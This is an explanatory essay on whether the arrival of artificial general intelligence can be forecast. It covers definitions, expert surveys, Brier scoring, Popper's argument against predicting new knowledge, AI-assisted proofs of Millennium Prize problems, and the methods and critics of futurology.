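# Whether the arrival of artificial general intelligence can be forecast, and what futurology can and cannot do

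## What is being forecast and how a forecast is judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. A forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline. Current timelines range from next year to several decades away, and some people think no method could produce a useful one.

Part of that spread is real disagreement about the technology, and part comes from people using the same name for different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes much of the apparent disagreement to definitions. It adds that people with similar training, working in the same organisation from the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. Clear definitions are therefore necessary for following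 the argument, but they won't end it.

### What counts as AGI

According to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" among computer scientists in 2001. One early definition required a machine to rival the human brain in complexity and to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Most later definitions leave out the brain and are based only on what the system can do, but they differ on how much it must be able to do.

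OpenAI has long defined AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. AI systems take the kinds of test that psychologists give people, and the results are combined into a score on which 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. Legg uses two thresholds, which The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so even for one forecaster with one view of the technology,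 the choice of definition moves the date by several years.

By some definitions, AGI has already arrived. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says it came with the first large language models. Agüera y Arcas argues that generality is separate from level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the early language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, disagrees and thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

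The dispute over what counts as AGI moved beyond academia in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and the society holds that no generally accepted test exists. Legg replied that the model did not, in his view, meet even OpenAI's definition, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

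More test results may not settle disputes of this kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes an argument from 2023, after a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. A forecast that gives a date without a definition can never turn out wrong, because the forecaster can always pick the definition afterwards.

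The effect of the definition on the forecast date is clearest when one group answers under several definitions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-range risks with 80 superforecasters (people with top records on short-range forecasting questions) and 89 experts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. This was defined as a single system that could hold up for two hours against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a particular Atari game quickly. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or an equally profound transformation, and a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world output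 exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

The last two figures deserve less weight than the first. They come from a follow-up survey that offered no reward for accuracy, and its answers are not very consistent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years. But careless answers are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the first figure and the other two. A system could pass the tests in the 2060 question in a laboratory while the economy stayed the same.

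### Capability, use and a changed society

Sarma and colleagues generalize that contrast between what a system can do in a laboratory and what happens to the economy. In their scheme, a capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Wide use comes when people build the capability into common products and ways of working. Society changes later still, when the effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or national security.

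The gaps between these can be long. After the first American factories electrified, it took two to four decades for productivity to rise across the sector. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the factory figure may be a poor guide to AI. But even if the gaps shrink, the targets remain distinct, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right.

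### Two questions put to AI researchers

The wording of a question can move the forecast date by decades, even when the question appears to be about the same event. The best-known example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They wrote two versions of the question of when machines will outperform people and gave each to different respondents.

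One version was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor". It counted an occupation as fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...", and full automation as the point when such machines "could be built" for every occupation. Both versions included instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

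| Question | Answers | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (all tasks) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (all occupations) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the two dates for even odds is very strange, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as also requiring economic deployment, which would explain the gap but contradicts the survey's instruction about feasibility. Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest in the 2024 preprint of the survey that some respondents may have made the same mistake, and that people may picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks.

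The questions differed in other ways too. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap.

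A smaller change of wording also mattered. The researchers asked half of the respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance by certain fixed years. On the question about tasks, the answers gave a 50% chance within 17 years in the first format and within 34 years in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the 2047 figure combines them.

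### Dates as probabilities

A timeline is best given as a probability for each date. The survey's combined forecast gives a 10% chance that machines will beat people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That leaves 40% for the years between and 50% for after 2047 or never. The median date, 2047, is only the point at which arrival becomes as likely as not, so the usual summary of the survey, "researchers expect AGI in 2047", is wrong. Two forecasters can share a median and still disagree badly if one puts nearly all the probability within five years of it and the other spreads it over a century.

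The 2047 date comes from averaging across respondents and is not the date that the typical respondent gave. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50% (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Suppose there were only three respondents, and they gave 90%, 40% and 20% for 2047. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, even though two of the three think arrival by then is unlikely. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also published by AI Impacts, rates the effect of taking medians across respondents instead as high, but its author has very low confidence that this would be an improvement.

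### Scoring a forecast

The standard way to judge a probability once the outcome is known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
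|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The rule squares the error so that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, which is not true of every scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance. Stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, which is 0.24. Stating 100% gives a worse expected score of 0.40, because there is a 40% chance of scoring 1. More generally, if the forecaster believes *p* and states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

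A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, events they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time, and so on. A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a mean squared error of 0.21. Someone who can identify the quarter of days on which rain is 90% likely, and who forecasts 90% on those days and 10% on the rest, is equally calibrated but has a mean squared error of 0.09.

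Ann gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and Bob gives it 60%. If it arrives by then, Bob gets the better score. He gave the event six times the probability that Ann did, so it is fair to trust his view of AI somewhat more than before. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours Ann by 2.25 to 1. Neither outcome can establish that either of them is calibrated, because calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies, and a single event has a frequency of 0% or 100%, which matches neither forecast. Ann could be perfectly calibrated even if AGI arrives by 2030, since one in ten of the events to which she gives a 10% chance should happen.

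It takes many cases to tell whether a forecaster is calibrated. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 10% chance, about 10 should happen, give or take 3. If the events a forecaster calls 10% likely actually have a 20% chance, about 20 should happen, give or take 4. The two forecasters are fairly easy to tell apart after 100 events, but after ten they often look the same. Splitting one timeline into yearly questions (AGI by 2028? by 2029?) doesn't provide more independent cases, because a single arrival date settles all the questions.

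We can only judge people on other questions and hope that the skill carries over. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-range questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events, and that the field has few resolved forecasts of its own to check against. Hadshar is similarly cautious about the superforecasters, whose records come mainly from short-range questions in geopolitics and economics.

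### Four claims inside one word

"Predicting AGI" can mean saying that it is possible, that it will arrive, roughly when it will arrive, or by what route. People often switch between these claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The main reason to think AGI is possible is that human brains are physical things and already have general intelligence. Some commentators deny that anyone will ever reach AGI, though *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that even this denial assumes some definition of it. Even if AGI is possible, it may never arrive, because war, economic collapse or a deliberate halt could stop the work. The survey question about tasks excluded most of these possibilities by asking respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Its 2047 date depends on that assumption, so anyone who thinks the assumption might fail should choose a later date for a forecast made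 without it.

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the route to AGI, with some expecting larger models to be enough and others expecting that new breakthroughs would be needed. A person can be right about either the route or the date without being right about the other. The early definition that required brain-like complexity specified a route as well as a target, and language models have since advanced considerably without learning as humans do.

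Distinguishing the claims matters most when someone argues against one of them, because the others may still hold. For example, a proof that nobody can foresee the design of a future machine would not show that such a machine is impossible. Some people deny that anyone can know whether AGI will come, when, or by what route. Others give dates, and others defend only wide ranges of dates.

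## The argument that new knowledge cannot be predicted

People who think nobody can predict when AGI will arrive often rely, knowingly or not, on an argument by the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he used it against "historicism", his name for theories, above all Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history by discovering its laws or rhythms. The argument may also work against AGI timelines, because building AGI will probably take some knowledge that nobody has yet.

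The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of history that corresponds to theoretical physics.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is mistaken, and historicism collapses.

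*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's reason, in brief, is that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". To predict a discovery in full, a forecaster has to state what the discovery is. If a physicist could write down the theory that physicists will find in 2040, and had good grounds for believing it, the discovery would have happened today.

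Popper admits that this is not yet a proof. His proof is about a predictor, human or machine, that tries to work out its own future results. Either it finishes early, in which case it already has the results and they are no longer future ones, or its answer comes too late to be a prediction. He extends this to whole societies of predictors. The proof only covers self-prediction, though. A teacher can predict quite well what a class will know by the summer because the teacher already knows it, but nobody already knows what humanity as a whole will learn.

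McDonough bases the claim instead on Popper's view that the world is more like a cloud than a clock. This seems a weaker basis, because meteorologists still forecast the weather, with errors they can measure, even though clouds are hard to predict.

Popper also immediately limits his conclusion by allowing predictions that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions", as in some economic theories. One such prediction is "If companies train models with ten times the compute, the models will make fewer errors". "AGI will arrive in 2031" qualifies only if the forecaster can say what the arrival depends on.

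### Laws, trends and one caterpillar

Later in the book Popper makes a separate argument, based on the difference between laws and trends, which would apply even if no one discovered anything new. A law of nature holds everywhere, and combined with a description of the starting conditions it yields a prediction. A trend is a fact about one place and period, such as the growth of a country's population over three centuries. It continues only while the conditions behind it continue, and Popper warns that a trend that has lasted hundreds or even thousands of years may change within a decade. He thinks the central mistake of historicists is to treat trends as if they did not depend on conditions.

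Watching a trend for longer doesn't turn it into a law, because testing a law takes many cases and human history has happened only once. Popper argues that even the most careful observation of a single caterpillar would not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. People do predict this, because they have seen other caterpillars, and someone who understood insect development well enough might be able to predict it from one. So a forecaster can overcome this problem with either similar cases or a good account of the mechanism. Popper accepts that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, since the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but he thinks modern society is nothing like that.

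AI progress looks like the case of the single caterpillar. No other civilisation has built AGI, so nobody can check whether a curve that has risen steadily for ten years usually keeps rising or flattens. Forecasters can, however, ask which conditions keep the curve rising. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes testing this by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have appeared.

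Armstrong and colleagues apply this test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which treats brain growth, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions and predicts the date of the next one from their spacing. That spacing looks largely accidental, because a different climate could have changed when farming began, and Europe might have industrialised later without large coal reserves. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does better on the test. They find it hard to imagine a surviving technological civilisation in which it would have failed, though they concede that it may need a free market.

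Trends can still be useful for forecasting. But a date extrapolated from a trend is conditional, and the forecaster should also estimate how likely the condition is to last.

### The wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells Popper's main argument as a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that the wheel has just been invented, so nobody will invent it in the future. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists of a radically new concept.

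But the forecaster could have avoided this problem by saying "within ten years, somebody will find a way to move heavy loads with far less effort". That describes what the invention does, and the forecaster could say it without having the idea of a wheel. Most definitions of AGI also describe what it does, so MacIntyre's story is an objection to forecasting the design of AGI but hardly an objection to forecasting that somebody will build it.

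In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which draws conclusions about the future from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 had no conception of the internet or nuclear power, rather than thinking them unlikely. This is a problem for anyone who lists the possible routes to AGI and divides 100% among them, because that leaves no probability for routes nobody has thought of. A careful forecaster will keep some for those routes, but it is hard to see why 10% would be a better figure than 50%.

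### What can be known about a discovery in advance

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* criticizes the claim that new knowledge cannot be predicted as true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now. The article compares this to a professor telling students they can't know the right answers to questions they don't know the right answers to. The professor is correct, but hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions.

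This seems right as a criticism of Popper's claim to have a strictly logical argument. It weakens the practical conclusion much less, and the article itself states that unforeseen knowledge will probably continue to shape history. That claim is an ordinary inference from the past, but it is also a long-range forecast about the growth of knowledge. Anyone who relies on it therefore accepts that at least one such forecast can be reasonable.

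McDonough objects to a different step, arguing that even if discoveries are unpredictable, history is unpredictable only where discoveries affect it. McDonough uses this to defend Oswald Spengler, who believed that cultures have a destiny which some people can sense, and compares such people to an experienced policeman who can tell that a clever young thief will steal again, whatever the boy has promised. This is a weak method because Spengler offers no way to check whether anyone has sensed a destiny correctly. The logical point is sound but doesn't help with forecasting AGI, because discoveries would bring its arrival date forward.

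A more useful reply, and the one that matters for AGI, is that people can know a lot about a discovery without knowing its content. Mises Wire mentions, but doesn't develop, the example of people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a set. Similarly, someone doing a crossword can predict that they will finish by lunch without knowing any of the remaining answers, because they know how long crosswords usually take them.

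So the limit on predicting content holds, but it is close to a truism, since nobody can write out a proof or a design that nobody has. The limit on predicting dates is weaker and comes more from missing evidence than from logic. To date a discovery, a forecaster needs some idea of how many new ideas are still missing and how quickly ideas of that kind arrive. Suppose they arrive at random, one after another, each taking ten years on average. There is then an even chance of having all the missing ideas within about 7 years if one is missing, and within about 47 years if five are. A forecaster who can't tell whether one or five are missing can still give a probability for each date, but should spread those probabilities over decades.

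### Grind and insight

Whether AGI has this problem depends on what building it still requires. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where people can be confident of reaching the goal by applying work and resources, from "insight", where they need new and unexpected ideas. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree. Grind is fairly predictable, and project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it.

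Forecasts that date AGI by the growth of computing power mostly depend on the assumption that steady work without new insights is enough. Deutsch argued in 2012 that AGI instead needs a fundamental advance in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues think that one of the few convincing cases for steady work being enough is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. In principle, engineers could do this without understanding intelligence.

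Their example for insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. They asked, "How would one go about predicting when it will be solved?" They thought timelines would be much less reliable if building AGI was about that hard.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after several independently written checkers had accepted it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes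 a separate check he ran, which found no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

Three months earlier, in August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. The attempt did raise the proven minimum share of the function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been a fair judgement of the mathematics, but it was a badly misleading guide to when the problem would be solved, because the ability of the AI systems working on it was changing much faster than the state of the problem itself.

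### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000. The argument about insight can be compared with actual forecasts about these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) project that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. In one question, FRI asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

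LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the panel's answers from August and September 2025. The median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely among themselves. For 2040, a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. The most confident tenth gave at least 95%, and the least confident tenth gave at most 10%.

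Much of the disagreement was about insight. The sceptics wrote that these problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs", that AI could only apply known techniques, and that mathematicians had solved just one of the seven in 25 years. The optimists cited gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on any of the problems.

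The sceptics' historical argument is less decisive than it looks. If solutions arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). One solution in 25 years gives a 45% chance of another within the 15 years to 2040. But the problems are much older than the prize. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster interviewed in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, puts their average age at about 100 years. For seven problems, that is one solution in about 700 problem-years, which gives a 12% chance of solving at least one of the remaining six by 2040. Neither figure takes AI into account. Forecasters can use past discoveries to estimate the probability of an insight, but here the estimate changes almost fourfold with the choice of starting date.

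Mayland gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates. Hassabis's statement influenced him most, and he thought other forecasters had underrated it. He was right to take it seriously. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on August 28, 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on Navier–Stokes, and that within 88 hours they had proved that the equations sometimes break down. Hassabis had named roughly the right date, and DeepMind had apparently picked the right problem, although OpenAI solved it.

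By the end of 2026, AI had solved one of the problems and helped to solve another. But the panel's question is still open because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives the institute sole authority over awards. Acceptance requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. A panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

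The two-year wait rules out acceptance before late 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be "no". Mayland had read the rules and gave 2% for that reason. The answer for 2030 depends on how fast the institute works. In the one case so far, the Poincaré conjecture, it took about seven years after publication. The Brier scores (lower is better) for the 2030 question show how much this matters:

| Probability given for 2030 | Score if Clay accepts a solution by then | Score if it doesn't |
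|---|---|---|
| 10% (a quarter of experts gave this or less) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% (median expert) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% (Mayland) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% (a quarter of experts gave this or more) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Although the proofs already exist, a delay at the institute would reverse the ranking of these forecasts. An expert who thought AI could not do the mathematics would score as well as one who expected it to succeed but also expected slow paperwork.

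Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, has a stricter condition. The AI has to work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the result. In June 2026, less than three months before OpenAI's agents had their proof, the median forecast was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, so the figure doesn't deserve much weight.

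### Whether compute can buy insight

The events of 2026 are consistent with Popper's claim that the content of new knowledge cannot be predicted. No forecaster on the panel could have sketched either proof, but they didn't need to, because sensible people can put probabilities on an insight before anyone has it. It is much harder to say whether those probabilities are any good. The two solutions came within three months of each other and from the same general advance in AI, so they are closer to one test than two. Most experts seem to have expected the mathematics later than it came, but some of them were allowing for the two-year rule, and nobody asked them simply when a correct proof would exist. Hassabis came close, but he had inside knowledge of the work, and one success among the many confident statements by heads of AI companies is weak evidence that such statements are reliable.

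The panel also had an easier task than the one Armstrong and colleagues described. It could be right if any of six open problems was solved, whereas they asked only about the Riemann hypothesis. Their pessimism about that narrower question still looks reasonable, since little public evidence in August 2026 pointed to a proof in November.

The case that compute can produce insight rests mainly on Navier–Stokes. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work in less than four days, so the result looks like the product of a large amount of routine work. It wasn't a single lucky run, either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*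 (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result in November, on the same day as the Riemann proof.

The Riemann proof fits this picture less well. Torres relays Quanta's description of months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human insight went into Navier–Stokes as well. Quanta noted that OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after one by Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge. Compute produced the last part of a very long project, after mathematicians had done much of the earlier work for free.

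Armstrong and colleagues define grind partly by the confidence that effort will be enough, and nobody had that confidence about the Riemann hypothesis in August, when Claude failed. Companies have little reason to announce large runs that produced nothing, so outsiders can't work out how often paying for one yields an insight. The most plausible reading is that companies can buy some insights by paying for large runs once a good enough model exists. Forecasters then face the difficulty of predicting when that model will exist, rather than when someone will have the idea.

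Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this because a computer can check a proof that no person yet understands. An AI system can therefore try an enormous number of ideas and keep the ones that pass. To test a new idea about how to build AGI, researchers have to train a model and see how it behaves, which is slow and expensive, and they may disagree about the result.

Mayland's forecast for 2040 rested partly on the expectation that very powerful AI would exist by then and might make the problems solvable. That is a reasonable way to forecast a theorem, but using it to forecast when AGI will arrive would be circular. Forecasters could avoid this circularity by considering AI systems well short of AGI, which might supply the ideas that AGI still needs, as they did for number theory. In that case the date would depend more on budgets and chips, which are easier to forecast than ideas.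 How much more depends on how many of the missing ideas a machine can test with few resources.

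## Whether there is a science of futurology

No single science covers forecasts that depend on budgets, chips and new ideas. Since the 1940s, some scholars have tried to build a discipline for such questions. Ossip Flechtheim, a German political scientist who had fled the Nazis and was teaching in the United States, coined the word "futurology" in 1943. Two years later he called for universities to teach courses on the future. In 1969 he recalled wanting scholars to try to establish how credible and how probable forecasts were, which is a more modest aim than a science of the future itself.

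### Delphi surveys and scenarios

The best-known methods came from RAND, where researchers were advising the US Air Force on nuclear strategy. One of them was the mathematician Olaf Helmer. In 1959 he and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that some fields have to make do with rules that allow exceptions, and that expert judgement is a legitimate basis for prediction there. The Delphi method, which Helmer developed with colleagues, collects that judgement in rounds. A Delphi survey about AGI would go roughly like this:

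1. The organisers ask each member of a panel for the year by which AGI is as likely as not. The members answer separately and anonymously.
2. The organisers send everyone the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Members may revise their answers, and anyone who stays outside the range has to give reasons.
3. The organisers circulate those reasons without names. Members revise again, and some write counter-arguments.
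4. Members read the counter-arguments and give a final answer. The median becomes the group's forecast, and the remaining spread shows how much the members still disagree.

Because the panellists are anonymous, a junior one can contradict a famous one without embarrassment. In the first experiment, in the early 1950s, Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers from 167 to 360.

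The answers converged, but that doesn't show that they became more accurate, and nobody has ever found out the right number. Panellists may move towards the median because they have learned something, or because outliers have to explain their answers in writing. In 1974 Harold Sackman, also at RAND, recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until experiments had shown that it worked. Later experiments had more favourable results. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat the combined answers of people who had not interacted in 12 studies and did worse in two. But most of those studies used general-knowledge questions or short-range forecasts, so they are weak evidence that the method can forecast a date decades away.

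Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who studied how nuclear wars might begin, made scenarios popular. *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research* (Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller, 2015) still uses the definition he and Anthony Wiener gave in 1967, which describes scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" that draw attention to causes and decision points. Someone writing an AGI scenario might start with a company that has AGI in 2030 and work out who paid for its data centres, where the electricity came from and why no government intervened. At each step, the writer also asks what each actor could have done to prevent or speed up the next one.

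Detail makes a scenario more useful for planning but less likely to come true. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has an 11% chance of happening as written. Scenario writing is therefore a different activity from forecasting. Kahn did both, and his forecasts had mixed results. The sociologist Wendell Bell, whose definition Kuusi and colleagues adopt, thought the field should deal with "possible, probable and preferable futures". Only the probable ones require a forecast, and deciding which futures are preferable belongs to ethics and politics.

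### The case against calling it a science

Critics point out that futurologists have no scientific laws of their own, cannot repeat their experiments, may wait decades to learn whether they were right, and study something that does not exist yet.

In *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, the German philosopher Armin Grunwald argues that researchers can't prove a law that one state of society always leads to another. They would have to recreate the first state and see the same result again, but people learn from what happened last time and act differently. This goes further than Popper's complaint that history has happened only once, since even a second run would not be a fair repeat.

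Geologists can't rerun the ice ages, but they can rely on laws from physics and chemistry. Futurologists can likewise borrow from demography or engineering. For example, forecasts of the number of secondary-school pupils in ten years are usually good, because most of those children are already alive. An AGI forecaster has much less to borrow, since nobody has an equally good theory of how fast research progresses.

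Slow feedback is a more serious problem. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, so they can drop methods that fail. Someone who forecasts thirty years ahead may get only one or two results in a career. Grunwald also notes that nobody can ever check forecasts about options that people didn't choose. Bad methods can therefore survive for a long time.

Grunwald also argues that nobody can establish how reliable such a forecast is, because a statement about its reliability would be another forecast, whose own reliability would have to be established, and so on forever. This argument is too strong, because it applies equally to a weather service, which assumes that its forecasts will be about as accurate next year as they were last year. Every use of past evidence involves some assumption of that kind. The assumption is safe for weather and shaky for AGI only because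 the evidence for weather is so much better.

### Present futures and future presents

In a later essay, *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, Grunwald accepts that the future is out of reach and proposes that researchers study something else. He takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann a distinction between "present futures", which are the pictures of the future that people have now, and "future presents", which are the situations that will actually exist. Researchers can study only the present futures. "AGI will arrive by 2032" is then a statement that someone has put together today from the materials available today. Grunwald lists six kinds of material, and a forecast of AGI could contain all of them:

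| Material | Example in a forecast of AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|
| Established knowledge | Training compute has grown for years |
| Estimates that current knowledge supports | Companies can afford several more years of growth |
| Values and expectations about society | Machines ought to free people from work |
| Assumptions that other things stay the same | There will be no major war or financial crash |
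| Suppositions that the forecaster takes as given | More compute will be enough |
| Utopian or speculative ideas | AGI will quickly cure every disease |

Once someone has broken a forecast into parts like this, others can check and dispute each part. Grunwald thinks we should judge forecasts by how well they withstand this scrutiny. A fortune-teller may get a date right, but nobody can examine the reasons for the prediction.

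This is good advice, and following it would show how much some AGI forecasts depend on assuming that more compute will be enough. But the quality of a forecast's grounds can't fully replace accuracy as a test, because people know which kinds of grounds to trust largely from seeing which kinds have led to accurate forecasts before. Grunwald presumes that well-grounded predictions are mostly more accurate than groundless ones, and if they weren't, there would be little reason to prefer them.

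Present futures are worth studying anyway, because forecasts can have large effects whether or not they are true. In 1986 Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could build any object atom by atom. Nobody has built one, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that it was impossible. But Grunwald says the idea considerably influenced public funding for nanotechnology in the United States. An AGI timeline can likewise attract a lot of money even if it is wrong.

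Martin Sand, another philosopher of technology, thinks this approach gives up too much. In *How the future has a grip on US*, he agrees that nobody can compare a claim about the future with the facts, because those facts don't exist yet. But he argues that nobody can observe the past either, and people still know a lot about it. In both cases, they draw inferences from present evidence. Sand also accuses the sceptics of inconsistency, because they are confident that the future is open but could only have inferred that from present evidence.

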